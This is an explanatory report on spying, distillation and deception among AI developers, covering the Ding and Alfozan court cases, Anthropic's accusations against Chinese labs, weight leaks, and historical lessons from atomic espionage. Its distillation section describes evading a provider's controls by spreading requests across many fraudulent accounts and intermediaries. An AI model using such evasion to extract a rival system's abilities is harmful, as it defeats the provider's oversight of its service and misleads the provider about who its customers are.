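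Meta went further in April 2025, when it advertised a high ranking for its model Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena, a site where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta had entered a version tuned for conversation but released a different version, which ranked much lower. Its announcement labeled the entered version experimental, but readers could easily have missed the distinction. LMArena said that Meta had not interpreted the site's rules as LMArena expected, and then tightened them. Meta gave a misleading impression of a product that people could download, but whether it intended to deceive depends on what its staff thought readers would understand.

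### Decoys against copying

A developer can also use false information to catch or frustrate somebody who copies its work. Google suspected Microsoft's search engine, Bing, of copying its results, so in late 2010 Google engineers chose about 100 nonsense search terms and made Google return an unrelated page for each. They then searched for the terms on laptops that used Microsoft's browser and toolbar. Within weeks, Bing was returning the planted pages for a handful of the terms.

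Google called this copying. Microsoft denied it and said Bing learned from many signals, including consenting customers' clicks. The decoys proved that Google's results were influencing Bing, but did not show what Microsoft had intended.

An AI developer could plant markers in its model's answers in the same way, to find out whether a competitor was using those answers for distillation. Other decoys would waste a thief's time. If a thief steals notes on 100 training methods and knows that five are false, but not which five, it may have to test all 100. Such decoys work even if the developer announces that it uses them, whereas a bluff fails once the rival sees through it.

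Decoys can also mislead people the developer did not mean to fool. Honest customers may receive a corrupted answer, and new employees may trust a false document. Fake test results are the most dangerous decoys. If they make a system look close to superintelligence, a government that steals them may believe them and attack.

### Campaigns against data centres

A state can also try to slow a rival by misleading the rival's public. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of ChatGPT accounts, both probably Chinese, that the company banned. The people behind one group posed as Americans and published comments and cartoons blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. OpenAI thinks they probably worked for a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. The second group was linked to accounts on X that falsely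 claimed ChatGPT users' data had leaked.

This is good evidence of deception, because members of the first group asked ChatGPT to edit work reports that described their methods, including how they avoided detection. But outsiders cannot inspect the accounts, and OpenAI was one of the targets. The company found that most of the posts attracted little or no attention.

In August, X said it had found 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Axios' *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026) reports that about 200 of them had posted about data centres and energy. Elon Musk owns X and depends on data centres for his AI business.

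The operators lied about who they were, but much of what they posted was true. Some of the posts that OpenAI found linked to genuine news stories about electricity prices. Richards (2026), in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims*, similarly reports that nearly all the examples in an analysis by the security company Alethea repeated or adapted the work of American journalists and researchers. Alethea, which tracked Russian, Chinese and Iranian accounts and media, told Richards that it had not tried to measure the effect on public opinion.

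Some people allege a much larger campaign. IANS's *China targets US AI buildout* covers a congressional hearing in September 2026 at which Sam Lyman of the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a cryptocurrency advocacy group, alleged that non-profit organisations supported by a businessman in Shanghai had affected 21 local campaigns and contributed to delays or cuts in projects worth about $23.6 billion. Those figures do not separate what the organisations did from what residents would have done anyway, and Lyman accepted that Americans had genuine concerns. Michigan Public's *The theory taking the rich by storm* (2026), a story by the American broadcaster NPR, found little direct evidence in a report the institute had published in May. Several groups named in the report denied any Chinese funding or involvement.

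Kevin O'Leary, an investor in a huge data centre planned for Utah, claimed to have "irrefutable" evidence that local opponents were working for China. He accused one group, Alliance for a Better Utah, of receiving millions of dollars from the Chinese Communist Party. NPR checked the group's tax records and found revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, similar to other years. The group denied the accusation, as did a consultancy O'Leary had also named. Richards reports that O'Leary later said he had "no evidence" and now faces a defamation suit. His claim was baseless, though he may have believed it when he made it.

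Chinese influence is a poor explanation for the strength of the opposition. In early August, 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up 12 percentage points from the spring, and a few hundred accounts with hardly any readers could not have caused a change of that size. Darren Linvill, who studies foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, told NPR that he couldn't rule out secret payments to influencers but that China had no need to make them. In *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, Masley also concludes that foreign actors have shown interest in the debate without clearly affecting it. Richards points out that the accusation helps the industry, because opponents are easier to dismiss if people think they work for a foreign power.

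### Do warnings of danger serve to slow competitors?

Critics of the leading AI companies suspect them of exaggerating AI's dangers to obtain rules that smaller competitors cannot afford to follow. In October 2025 David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, accused Anthropic of using "fear-mongering" to shape regulation in its own favour. Dario Amodei replied that his company had supported a Californian safety law that exempted developers with annual revenue below $500 million. Such a law would burden Anthropic and spare most start-ups, but it could still help the largest companies if compliance costs discouraged a smaller one from growing past the limit.

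A company's warning is more believable if the company gives up something a cynical rival would want to keep, such as by delaying its own product or accepting inspectors. Only demanding limits on others involves no such sacrifice. Even a delay can be ambiguous, since the product may not be ready.

Commercial interests can distort the opposite message too. An essay in Time argues that describing AI as an arms race helps researchers and investors who expect to profit from racing. Neither motive settles whether the danger is real. Many scientists with nothing to sell have given the same warnings, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely about the dangers. To prove that a company's warnings were deceptive, a critic would need evidence that its executives did not believe them, such as an internal message in which they said so, and Sacks offered no such evidence.

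## What spying on AI developers is on record?

Courts have tested a few accusations of spying on AI developers. The rest depend on what a company or government says it found, and outsiders can rarely examine the evidence. The case that has gone furthest in court concerns a Google engineer who copied files about AI supercomputers while setting up a business in China.

### Linwei Ding and Google

In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted the engineer Linwei Ding of seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. Economic espionage is narrower than spying in the ordinary sense, because prosecutors must prove that the thief knew or intended that a foreign government would benefit.

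According to the US Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, Ding uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential material to his personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. Infobae's *Condenan a un exingeniero de Google por robar secretos comerciales* (2026), citing Reuters, instead gives a total of about 14,000 pages, of which 105 contained trade secrets. The secrets covered Google's own AI chips, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. They would have helped a rival build and run such a machine, but the rival would still have had to train its own model.

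Ding began discussing a job as chief technology officer of a young Chinese company, Rongshu, in about June 2022. The next year he founded his own company, Zhisuan, and told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a Zhisuan document from November 2023 about Google's system: "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China, an intern used Ding's identification card to make him appear to be at his office. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, Ding downloaded the files to his own computer.

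Ding's lawyers argued that the documents weren't trade secrets, because a great many Google employees and contractors could read them, and that nobody had shown any commercial use of them. The jury disagreed. But in August the judge, Vince Chhabria, threw out all seven espionage convictions, as Reuters reported in *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He found too little evidence that, when Ding copied the files, he meant to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would. Some of the prosecution's best evidence concerned events at least several months after the uploads. In late 2023 Ding applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai and wrote that he wanted to help China match international standards in computing infrastructure.

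Chhabria's ruling described the theft as "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*. When Chhabria sentenced Ding on 1 September, he called it a "systematic, brazen effort to steal Google's property". Prosecutors had asked for nearly six years in prison (Atkins, 2026, *Feds Want Ex-Google Engineer To Get Over 5 Yrs For AI Theft*), and the defence had asked for three months of home confinement. Chhabria sentenced him to a year less one day in prison, followed by two years of supervised release, and ordered him to pay Google about $189,000. Mint reports that he was also fined $25,000, but Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, puts the fine at $2,500.

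The first American convictions for economic espionage involving AI stood for less than seven months before the acquittal. The Justice Department is appealing to restore them, and MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft* reports that Ding is appealing too.

On 19 October the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the start-up programme MiraclePlus and three related companies. It said MiraclePlus had funded Zhisuan in return for a share of the business. MiraclePlus denied ever investing in Zhisuan, according to The Straits Times' *US sanctions Chinese venture firm in Google AI secrets case* (2026). China's commerce ministry said the country's progress in AI had nothing to do with stealing trade secrets, the Associated Press reported in *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026). The jury's verdict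 was on Ding alone, so it does not settle whether MiraclePlus did anything wrong.

### Abdulrahman Alfozan and OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI's security staff found a thumb-sized recorder, wrapped in toilet paper, plugged into the back of a television in an executive conference room in San Francisco. Federal agents arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer at the company, on 9 October. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting or trying to intercept conversations, which carries a maximum sentence of five years, but not with espionage or stealing trade secrets. He has pleaded not guilty.

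Prosecutors believe that Alfozan planted the recorder on about 28 September. CBS News' *Ex-OpenAI engineer accused of planting bug in office* reports their claim that he had used his wife's account with an AI chatbot to learn how to make a device record continuously, start when somebody spoke, and encrypt its memory card. The conference room had no camera at the time, but nearby cameras showed him close to it nearly a dozen times that month. The Korea Times' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) adds that an unattended bag in another room held his wallet and a second, similar recorder.

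OpenAI said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed or removed model weights, source code or customer data, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Here's what we know about the man* (2026). The conversations could still have been valuable, because executives used the room to discuss unpublished research, strategy and partnerships, and met government officials there around the time of the alleged bugging.

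American officials presented the arrest as a matter of national security. Kash Patel, the director of the FBI, said the device was meant to capture discussions of OpenAI's superintelligence technology. A law-enforcement official quoted in Hindustan Times' *FBI Explores Espionage Case Against Saudi OpenAI Suspect* was more cautious, saying the FBI was considering whether Alfozan had collected information to offer to the Saudi government later, even if nobody had recruited him. The official said the inquiry might lead to no further charges.

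The suspicion of a Saudi connection rests mainly on Alfozan's messages and travel plans. A member of the Saudi royal family repeatedly tried to recruit him to an AI venture and wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did. Prosecutors say Alfozan agreed but would not leave until his OpenAI shares had vested. The table draws on court filings and hearings that KSAT's *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room* (2026) and other outlets reported.

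| Prosecutors' point | Defence's answer |
|---|---|
| He had one-way tickets to Saudi Arabia for 12 October | He bought them more than two weeks before the alleged bugging, for about two months of paternity leave |
| A Saudi military official bought the tickets on which his wife and son left after his arrest | The official is his wife's brother-in-law and did not use military funds |
| He was in frequent contact with people linked to the Saudi government | He has no special or covert ties to it |
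| He has the money and connections to flee | He has lived in the United States for 15 years and was due for a citizenship interview in November |

None of the prosecutors' points shows that anybody asked him for secrets. A foreign company's job offer to an engineer would look much the same whether the company wanted his skills or secrets.

In mid-November, prosecutors conceded that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan was a spy, a thief of trade secrets or a foreign agent. In a new filing on 23 November, described in The Straits Times' *Detained ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026), they said they had found hundreds of audio files on his computer. These included dozens of OpenAI conversations from throughout September, many about "what may be trade secrets". He had apparently sorted the files by date and subject, transcribed them with AI, and uploaded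 some recordings to Dropbox. His phone held a photograph of what looked like confidential terms for a partnership between OpenAI and another company.

If those dates are right, the recorder in the conference room can't have made all the recordings, because prosecutors say he installed it only at the end of the month. The new evidence strengthens the charge of eavesdropping more than the suspicion of spying. An employee can have secret material on a computer without having stolen it, and prosecutors have not publicly shown that he passed any to Saudi Arabia.

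Magistrate judge Alex Tse refused Alfozan bail in October because he thought Alfozan might flee, but on 24 November he agreed to release him. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* reports his comment that the case was not, at that stage, about spying. He was deciding whether the existing charge justified jail before trial, and his remark does not rule out evidence of spying emerging later. A prosecutor told the same hearing that one of Alfozan's devices held 540 recordings and that his computer contained trade-secret material. Prosecutors opposing release had also complained that the defence wrongly assumed their investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026).

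Alfozan's bond is $1 million. He must pay half, and three friends guarantee the rest. He also has to wear a location monitor, obey a curfew and stay in northern California. Chhabria, who also presided over Ding's trial, has set Alfozan's for 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for a delay. *Former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a bug faces trial in January* (Constantin, 2026) reports two disputes over evidence. Chhabria worried that prosecutors were not giving the defence everything they should, and prosecutors object to the defence's plan to review the evidence with Claude, the AI model made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic.

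### Lawsuits between American companies

American developers also accuse one another. In September 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued OpenAI, alleging that it had hired xAI employees to obtain the company's secrets. A judge dismissed the suit in June 2026 and did not allow xAI to revise it again. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that xAI had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information. The ruling does not establish that the departing employees took nothing.

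Apple and OpenAI are accusing each other in a case about consumer devices. Apple sued in July 2026, alleging that two former employees had taken confidential information for OpenAI's hardware projects. OpenAI denied this and filed its own claims on 27 November. Those claims, summarised in Libnanews' *Industrial secrets* (2026), concern an engineer who left Apple for OpenAI in December 2025 and returned six months later. OpenAI says he sent its documents to personal accounts, including 76 pages about an unreleased component, and then briefed Apple managers on OpenAI's plans. Apple denies using him to get secrets, and the court has not ruled on either side's claims.

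Such cases are hard to judge because an engineer's experience is difficult to separate from an employer's secrets. A competitor that hires someone who knows which training methods failed may save months of work without receiving any files. To win a trade secrets case, the former employer usually has to identify the secret and show that the new employer improperly obtained or used it.

### The 2023 intrusion at OpenAI

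Early in 2023 a hacker from outside the company entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and took details about its technology from an employee discussion forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built and stored its models. The New York Times revealed the breach in July 2024.

OpenAI told its staff and board about the hack in April 2023. It did not tell the public or the FBI, because its executives thought the hacker was a private individual with no link to a foreign government and that nobody had taken information about customers or partners. Leopold Aschenbrenner, the former OpenAI researcher who wrote *Situational Awareness*, later warned the board that the company was doing too little to keep out Chinese and other foreign spies. OpenAI disputed his description of its security, and outsiders can't tell whether he was right about this case without knowing who the hacker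 was.

### How distillation works

A competitor can also learn from a model without breaking into the developer's computers or contacting its staff. In distillation, the competitor trains its own model, the student, to imitate the answers of the developer's model, the teacher. For example, a company that wanted a better programming model might train it on a rival model's answers to programming questions.

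1. It collects, say, 100,000 programming problems, concentrating on kinds that the teacher handles well and its own model handles badly.
2. It sends them to the teacher and saves the replies. It may ask for an explanation of each step, because that gives the student more to imitate than a bare solution.
3. It discards bad replies. With programs this is easy, since the company can run each one and see whether it works.
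4. It trains the student to predict the remaining replies, one token at a time. If the teacher wrote "return" where the student gave that word only a 20% probability, training adjusts the student's weights to make "return" more likely there.
5. It tests the student on new problems, finds the kinds it still gets wrong, and goes back to the teacher with more of them.

After millions of such adjustments, the student tends to solve similar problems much as the teacher does. It never receives the teacher's weights, and it may copy the teacher's mistakes as well as its skills.

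Developers do this with their own models all the time, usually to make a small, cheap model perform more like a large one. A developer that owns the teacher can also use the probabilities the teacher gave to every possible next word. If the teacher was 70% sure of one word and 25% sure of another, the student can learn both numbers. A customer normally sees only the chosen word, so the customer's student needs more examples to learn as much.

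Distilling a competitor's model requires many requests. The competitor may forbid distillation or block customers from some countries, so a company that wants to do it anyway may spread its requests over many accounts, use false names, or buy access through intermediaries.

### The accusations against Chinese developers

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of doing this to Claude. It counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, an average of about 670 per account. A busy programmer could reach that number in a few weeks, so the accounts would have been hard to spot one at a time. Anthropic says it linked the accounts to the companies through internet addresses, payment and request data, and information from other firms.

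DeepSeek is the most famous of the three, but Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 exchanges to it, less than 1% of the total, compared with more than 13 million to MiniMax and more than 3.4 million to Moonshot. These counts are an imperfect measure of what each company gained, because a few thousand well-chosen problems with full reasoning may do more to train a model than a million casual conversations.

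Anthropic could tell from its logs that a company asked for certain answers, but not that it trained a model on them. Staff at any developer also use competitors' models for testing and everyday programming. Anthropic says the requests were repetitive and concentrated on the abilities most useful for training, which makes ordinary use an unlikely explanation for most of them. But it has not let independent researchers examine its logs, and it competes with the companies it accused.

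The American government made a broader accusation in September. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes an advisory in which the National Security Agency (NSA), the FBI and the national cybersecurity agency accuse six companies based in China of extracting abilities from Claude, OpenAI's GPT, Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok on a large scale. An accusation from three agencies is more persuasive than one from a competitor if the agencies had their own evidence, but if they relied mainly on the developers' logs, they were largely repeating the developers' claims.

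China replied that distillation is common practice in the industry. The technique is common, but the reply does not address the complaint that companies used false accounts and broke the terms of service.

### Is distillation theft?

People who call distillation theft emphasise that a developer may spend hundreds of millions of dollars on research and training, and a competitor can then reproduce some of the resulting model's abilities for the price of its answers. The developer sold those answers on the condition that customers would not use them to build a competing model, so a customer who agreed to that under a false name obtained them by deceit.

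On the other side, the owner of the teacher model still has it, and the competitor or someone else paid for the answers. American trade-secret law allows reverse engineering, which means studying a product to find out how it works. The US Copyright Office also says that text written entirely by a machine has no copyright. Many writers and artists also say AI developers trained their own models on other people's work without asking. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a case over pirated books.

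How a company gained access to a model may matter more in law than the training. Trade-secret law does not protect someone who obtains a secret by misrepresentation, so a developer has a better case against the user of thousands of fraudulent accounts than against one customer who broke the terms under their own name. A court would still have to decide whether a model's ability counts as a secret if anyone can observe it by asking questions. Breach of contract is easier to prove, but suing a company in China would be slow, and a judgment might be impossible to enforce.

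Distillation is not clearly espionage either. The developer sells the model's answers, but forbids using them for distillation and may hide the reasoning behind them. Calling it theft is also politically useful, because a government can more easily justify sanctions and export controls against thieves than against customers who broke a contract.

### Has anyone stolen the weights of a frontier model?

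No theft of a frontier model's weights has been publicly confirmed. The International AI Safety Report, which a large group of scientists wrote with the backing of many governments, found none as of December 2025. The main cases of 2026 do not include a confirmed theft of weights either. Ding took plans for computing infrastructure, OpenAI says it has no sign that Alfozan took weights, and the developers accused of distillation had only the models' answers.

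Weights have leaked in less serious cases. In March 2023 somebody posted the weights of Meta's LLaMA online about a week after Meta began sharing them with approved researchers. In January 2024 a model called Miqu appeared online, and the head of the French developer Mistral said it was an older Mistral model that a customer's employee had leaked. Neither model was among the best in the world. In both cases the developer had already given copies to outsiders, so nobody had to break into its systems.

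Some people in the industry suspect that more serious thefts have already happened. Dario Amodei of Anthropic said in March 2025 that some algorithmic secrets worth $100 million were just a few lines of code. He was sure that people were trying to steal them and thought they might be succeeding. Amodei is well placed to know about attempts on his own company, but he named no thief and no stolen method. His warning also supported his request for the government to help AI companies with security.

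### What China accuses the United States of

The strongest public evidence of American spying on a Chinese technology company comes from NSA documents that Edward Snowden, a former contractor, leaked. Newspapers used them to report in 2014 that the agency had entered Huawei's servers and copied source code for some of its products. Huawei was then known mainly for telephone networks, but it now designs many of China's AI chips. American officials said they did not pass foreign companies' secrets to American competitors.

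China's more recent accusations have less public evidence behind them. In December 2024 its national cyber-emergency centre said that an American intelligence agency had attacked a materials research institute and a large technology company and stolen trade secrets from both. In October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security accused the NSA of a long intrusion into the centre that keeps the country's official time, and said it had irrefutable proof. None of the three targets was an AI developer, and no open trial has examined the evidence.

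DeepSeek reported large attacks on its service in January 2025, as its R1 model was making it famous. A Chinese security company traced some of them to internet addresses in the United States. That is weak evidence of who was responsible, because attackers often route their traffic through other people's computers. The reported attacks were also attempts to overload the service and guess passwords, which is different from stealing research.

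China has limited its researchers' travel as well. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that the authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Officials feared that travellers might reveal secrets, or that the Americans might detain them to gain bargaining power. Other reports that spring said DeepSeek's parent company was holding some employees' passports. These accounts rely on unnamed sources, and while they suggest that China fears losing secrets to the United States, they don't show that it has lost any.

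### How secrecy distorts the record

The known cases are a poor sample of all spying on AI developers. A theft becomes public only if somebody notices it and chooses to reveal it, and the best spies are the least likely to be noticed. Employees are probably overrepresented, since they leave download records and appear on office cameras. An intelligence agency that breaks in from abroad may leave much less evidence.

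Companies and governments have reasons not to disclose spying. A company that admits to an intrusion may frighten investors and customers, and the public learned of the 2023 intrusion at OpenAI only because insiders spoke to a newspaper. A government that detects a foreign spy may stay silent so that it can watch the spy or hide how it found out. Companies have more reason to publicise distillation, because it reflects less badly on their security and supports their case for restrictions on Chinese competitors.

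The record is also biased towards cases of spying on Americans. American prosecutors publish their charges, and defendants can contest them in open court. Chinese trials involving state secrets are normally closed, so a Chinese developer could lose as much as Google did without foreigners hearing of it. The known cases therefore can't show which country steals more from the other.

Secrecy can also make the threat look larger than it is. Early accusations attract more attention than later corrections, and far more people probably heard that Alfozan might be a Saudi spy than heard what prosecutors conceded in November. Investigators may also look harder at employees from some countries than from others. The Justice Department ended its China Initiative, a campaign against Chinese economic espionage, in 2022 after several prosecutions of academics collapsed and critics accused it of bias.

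The absence of a known weight theft is stronger evidence that none has happened if such thefts usually become public. If each theft had a 50% chance of becoming public, independently of the others, the chance that five thefts would all stay hidden would be about 3%. If each had a 10% chance, the chance of all staying hidden would be 59% for five thefts and 12% for 20. Nobody knows the true figure, but it is probably lowest for thefts by the states with the most capable hackers.

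## How much of a lead can theft erase?

No theft of a frontier model's weights is publicly known, so nobody has been able to measure how much time a thief would save. Historians have tried to measure the time saved in the case of the atomic bomb. Soviet spies took the American design during the Second World War, and the Soviet Union tested a copy in August 1949, four years after the United States tested the original.

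### What the atomic spies passed on

The Soviet Union's two most valuable spies were physicists at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory where the United States designed the atomic bomb. Klaus Fuchs was a German communist who had taken refuge in Britain and came to America with the British team. Theodore Hall volunteered to spy in 1944, at 19. He told his Soviet contact that he did not want the Soviet Union to face blackmail at a peace conference, so he was trying to erase the American lead.

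Both men described the design of the plutonium bomb. The simplest atomic bomb fires one piece of uranium-235 into another, but this method does not work with plutonium. A plutonium bomb needs a shell of explosives that crushes the core evenly from all sides, which is much harder to get right. The design was especially useful to the Soviet Union because the country had little rich uranium ore. Separating enough uranium-235 from poor ore would have been slow and expensive, whereas a reactor could turn ordinary uranium into plutonium. The theft therefore weakened the Western plan to hold the Soviet Union back by buying up the best ore.

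Other spies supplied more practical help. David Greenglass, a machinist at Los Alamos, handed over part of the bomb's trigger. Russell McNutt provided plans of the uranium plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. Alan Nunn May, a British physicist working in Canada, passed on reactor data and tiny samples of uranium. Altogether the Soviet Union received about 10,000 pages of technical material, although fewer than one in 1,000 of the project's employees were spies.

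The American government also revealed some of its secrets in the Smyth Report, an official account of the bomb project published within a week of the bombing of Hiroshima. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought the report was safe to publish because it left out the most technical details. But it showed which methods had worked and how large the effort had been, and Soviet managers used it as a checklist and as a textbook for new engineers.

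### What the Soviet Union still had to do

Soviet scientists had to check what they received, because the FBI might have planted false documents and the project's leaders had reason to fear that Stalin would have them shot if the first test failed. Having the design from two separate spies was reassuring, but Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific head, still had his staff repeat measurements and calculations, often without telling them that he had seen the American answers.

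The Soviets also had to find uranium, purify it, build reactors and extract the plutonium. This work took several hundred thousand people, many of them prisoners. In 1945 a Soviet team found about 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany, and Kurchatov reportedly said the find saved a year.

Soviet engineers had the American design, but they still took about as long as the Americans had to get from a first reactor to a first bomb test. The Americans took 31 months, starting in December 1942, and the Soviets took 32, starting in December 1946. But the war had devastated the Soviet Union, and without the spies its engineers might have needed much longer.

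### How much time did the spies save?

A US congressional committee estimated in 1951 that spies had saved the Soviet Union at least 18 months in building an atomic bomb. In *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), David Holloway puts the saving at two or three years, judging that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence about the American one. Michael Gordin, in *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), thinks it an open question whether the spies saved any time at all, because checking the stolen data took so much work.

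The committee had no access to Soviet records, and its estimate did not account for Hall, whose spying stayed secret until the 1990s. Holloway and Gordin had much better evidence, but they still had to imagine a Soviet project without spies. Holloway stresses how good the Soviet physicists were. The physicists tested a lighter and more powerful bomb of their own design in 1951, which fits his estimate.

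The answer also depends on what was delaying the project. The stolen design saved years if the bomb's designers would otherwise have spent them on false starts, but it saved little time if they would have finished before the plutonium was ready anyway. Gordin's lowest figure is hard to accept, since checking a design is usually quicker than inventing one. But he is probably right that the spies helped mainly by providing certainty. Soviet leaders knew that the plutonium route worked, so they did not have to spread their effort over many others.

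Even a small gain in time from spying may have had large effects. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in the late 1940s but agreed to it in 1950, and some historians think he was bolder partly because he now had the bomb. Spying also soured relations between the former allies. The discovery of Nunn May's espionage in 1946 may have reduced the chance that the United States would hand control of nuclear weapons to an international body.

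### Tacit knowledge

Stolen documents are less useful than they seem because they leave out tacit knowledge, the skill that people gain by practice and cannot fully write down. The philosopher Michael Polanyi made the idea famous. For example, a machinist knows by feel when a cut is going wrong, and someone else can't learn that from a written procedure.

Britain's bomb project suggests that a few experienced people are not enough either. British scientists had worked at Los Alamos and remembered a great deal, and Fuchs helped the British project while spying on it. Britain decided to build a bomb in January 1947 and tested one in October 1952, almost six years later. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that such cases show how much each country had to learn for itself. Britain also had much less money than the United States, which would explain some of the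 delay.

AI researchers also depend on tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which experiments are worth running and why a training run has gone wrong. A rival can acquire some of this by hiring people. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* cites a finding that 47% of top AI researchers in 2022 had taken their first degree in China, so Chinese developers have many people they could try to recruit. The Soviet Union had its own experts on the American project in the spies who escaped to Moscow, but it did not fully trust them and made little use of them.

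A stolen AI model could give a thief some of the expertise that stolen bomb plans leave out. A model that has learned to do AI research has some of a researcher's skill in its weights, so a thief who copied it could use it to do further research.

### How far behind is the second state?

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* lists the years in which countries acquired six strategic technologies. The United States and the Soviet Union were always the first two. Bostrom gives only years, so the lags in the table are calculated from the dates of the events.

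| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 49 months |
| Fusion bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | Less than 1 month |
| Intercontinental missile in service | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | A few months |
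| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | About 5 years |

Some of these lags look short because the second achievement was smaller. The Soviet bomb of 1953 got only part of its energy from fusion, and the Soviet Union did not test a true equivalent of the American bomb until 1955. The first American in space flew for 15 minutes, and no American orbited the Earth until nine months later.

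The table gives little support to the idea that theft keeps leads short. The fission bomb involved the most famous theft but had one of the longest lags. The United States matched the first satellite quickly because it already had its own satellite programme. A rival already working on the same technology may catch up almost as quickly without stealing anything.

### Weights and algorithmic secrets

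A thief can use stolen model weights as soon as they are loaded onto suitable chips. Atomic spies obtained nothing so immediately usable. Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* compares stealing weights to the Nazis getting an exact duplicate of every bomb made at Los Alamos. A duplicate bomb is as destructive as the original, but a copied model's usefulness depends on how many chips the thief has to run it. A thief with a tenth of the leader's chips can run roughly a tenth as many copies.

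The thief may be able to reduce this handicap. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, a 2025 opinion article, suggests that Chinese developers could distil a stolen model into smaller ones that are cheaper to run. The smaller models would probably lose some of the original's ability, and if the original's developer replaces its best model every six months, they would be out of date within half a year.

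Algorithmic secrets usually keep their value longer. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a report from the research organisation RAND (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), cites evidence that better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a year of progress in methods is worth as much as having nearly three times as many chips.

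Suppose a leader has five times as many chips as its rival and is a year ahead in methods. The rival effectively has about one fourteenth of the leader's computing power. Stealing all of the leader's methods would raise that to one fifth. The theft is valuable, but the rival would still be well behind until it got more chips. Secrets also lose their value if other researchers rediscover them or the developer publishes them.

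A secret method takes up far less data than a model's weights. Dean (2025), in *Security Forecast*, compares stealing a kilobyte of secrets each month, roughly a long paragraph, with stealing two terabytes of weights. He says the secrets would need about a million times less data, but his own figures give about two billion. An engineer could pass on a paragraph in conversation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that access to the weights can reveal some of the methods behind them, so one theft may provide both.

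The value of stolen methods depends on where progress comes from. If developers mainly get better models by using more chips, a thief who steals ideas gains little that could not have been worked out from published research. The thief could still save time by learning which data to use and how to keep thousands of chips working together. If progress depends on a few new ideas, a thief could save years of work by learning them in a single conversation.

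### How long are leads in AI?

Most estimates put the American lead over China at less than a year. Epoch AI calculated in January 2026 that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four months to 14. The article in The Cipher Brief gave a range of seven to ten months in 2025. DeepSeek came closer than that with R1, which it released about four months after OpenAI first previewed o1.

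*Mutually Assured Deregulation* measures the lead in test scores instead of months. In the votes on LMArena, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. On MMLU, a widely used test of general knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. These figures are old and probably exaggerate how far China had caught up, because when the leading models get nearly everything right on a test, their scores have to be close.

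Models that anyone can download also trail the best ones by only about three months on average, according to an October 2025 estimate by Epoch AI. If that still holds, stealing the weights of the best released model would put a thief only about three months ahead of someone who downloaded a free one. Stealing an unreleased model could save much more time, which is why The Cipher Brief's article treats such models as the main target.

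All of these lags already include the effects of any spying and distillation. A measured lead of seven months might have been two years without them, or it might have been seven months anyway. Nobody can tell from the lags alone how much theft has shortened them.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer is 12 months ahead of its rival, and the rival has a 40% chance each year of stealing its best model. After a theft the lead is only three months, because the rival needs time to get the model working. The expected lead after one year is 0.6 × 12 + 0.4 × 3, or 8.4 months. The table shows the expected lead for other chances of theft and longer periods, if both sides otherwise advance at the same speed.

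| Yearly chance of theft | Expected lead after 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11.1 months | 10.3 months | 9.6 months |
| 40% | 8.4 months | 6.2 months | 4.9 months |
| 70% | 5.7 months | 3.8 months | 3.2 months |

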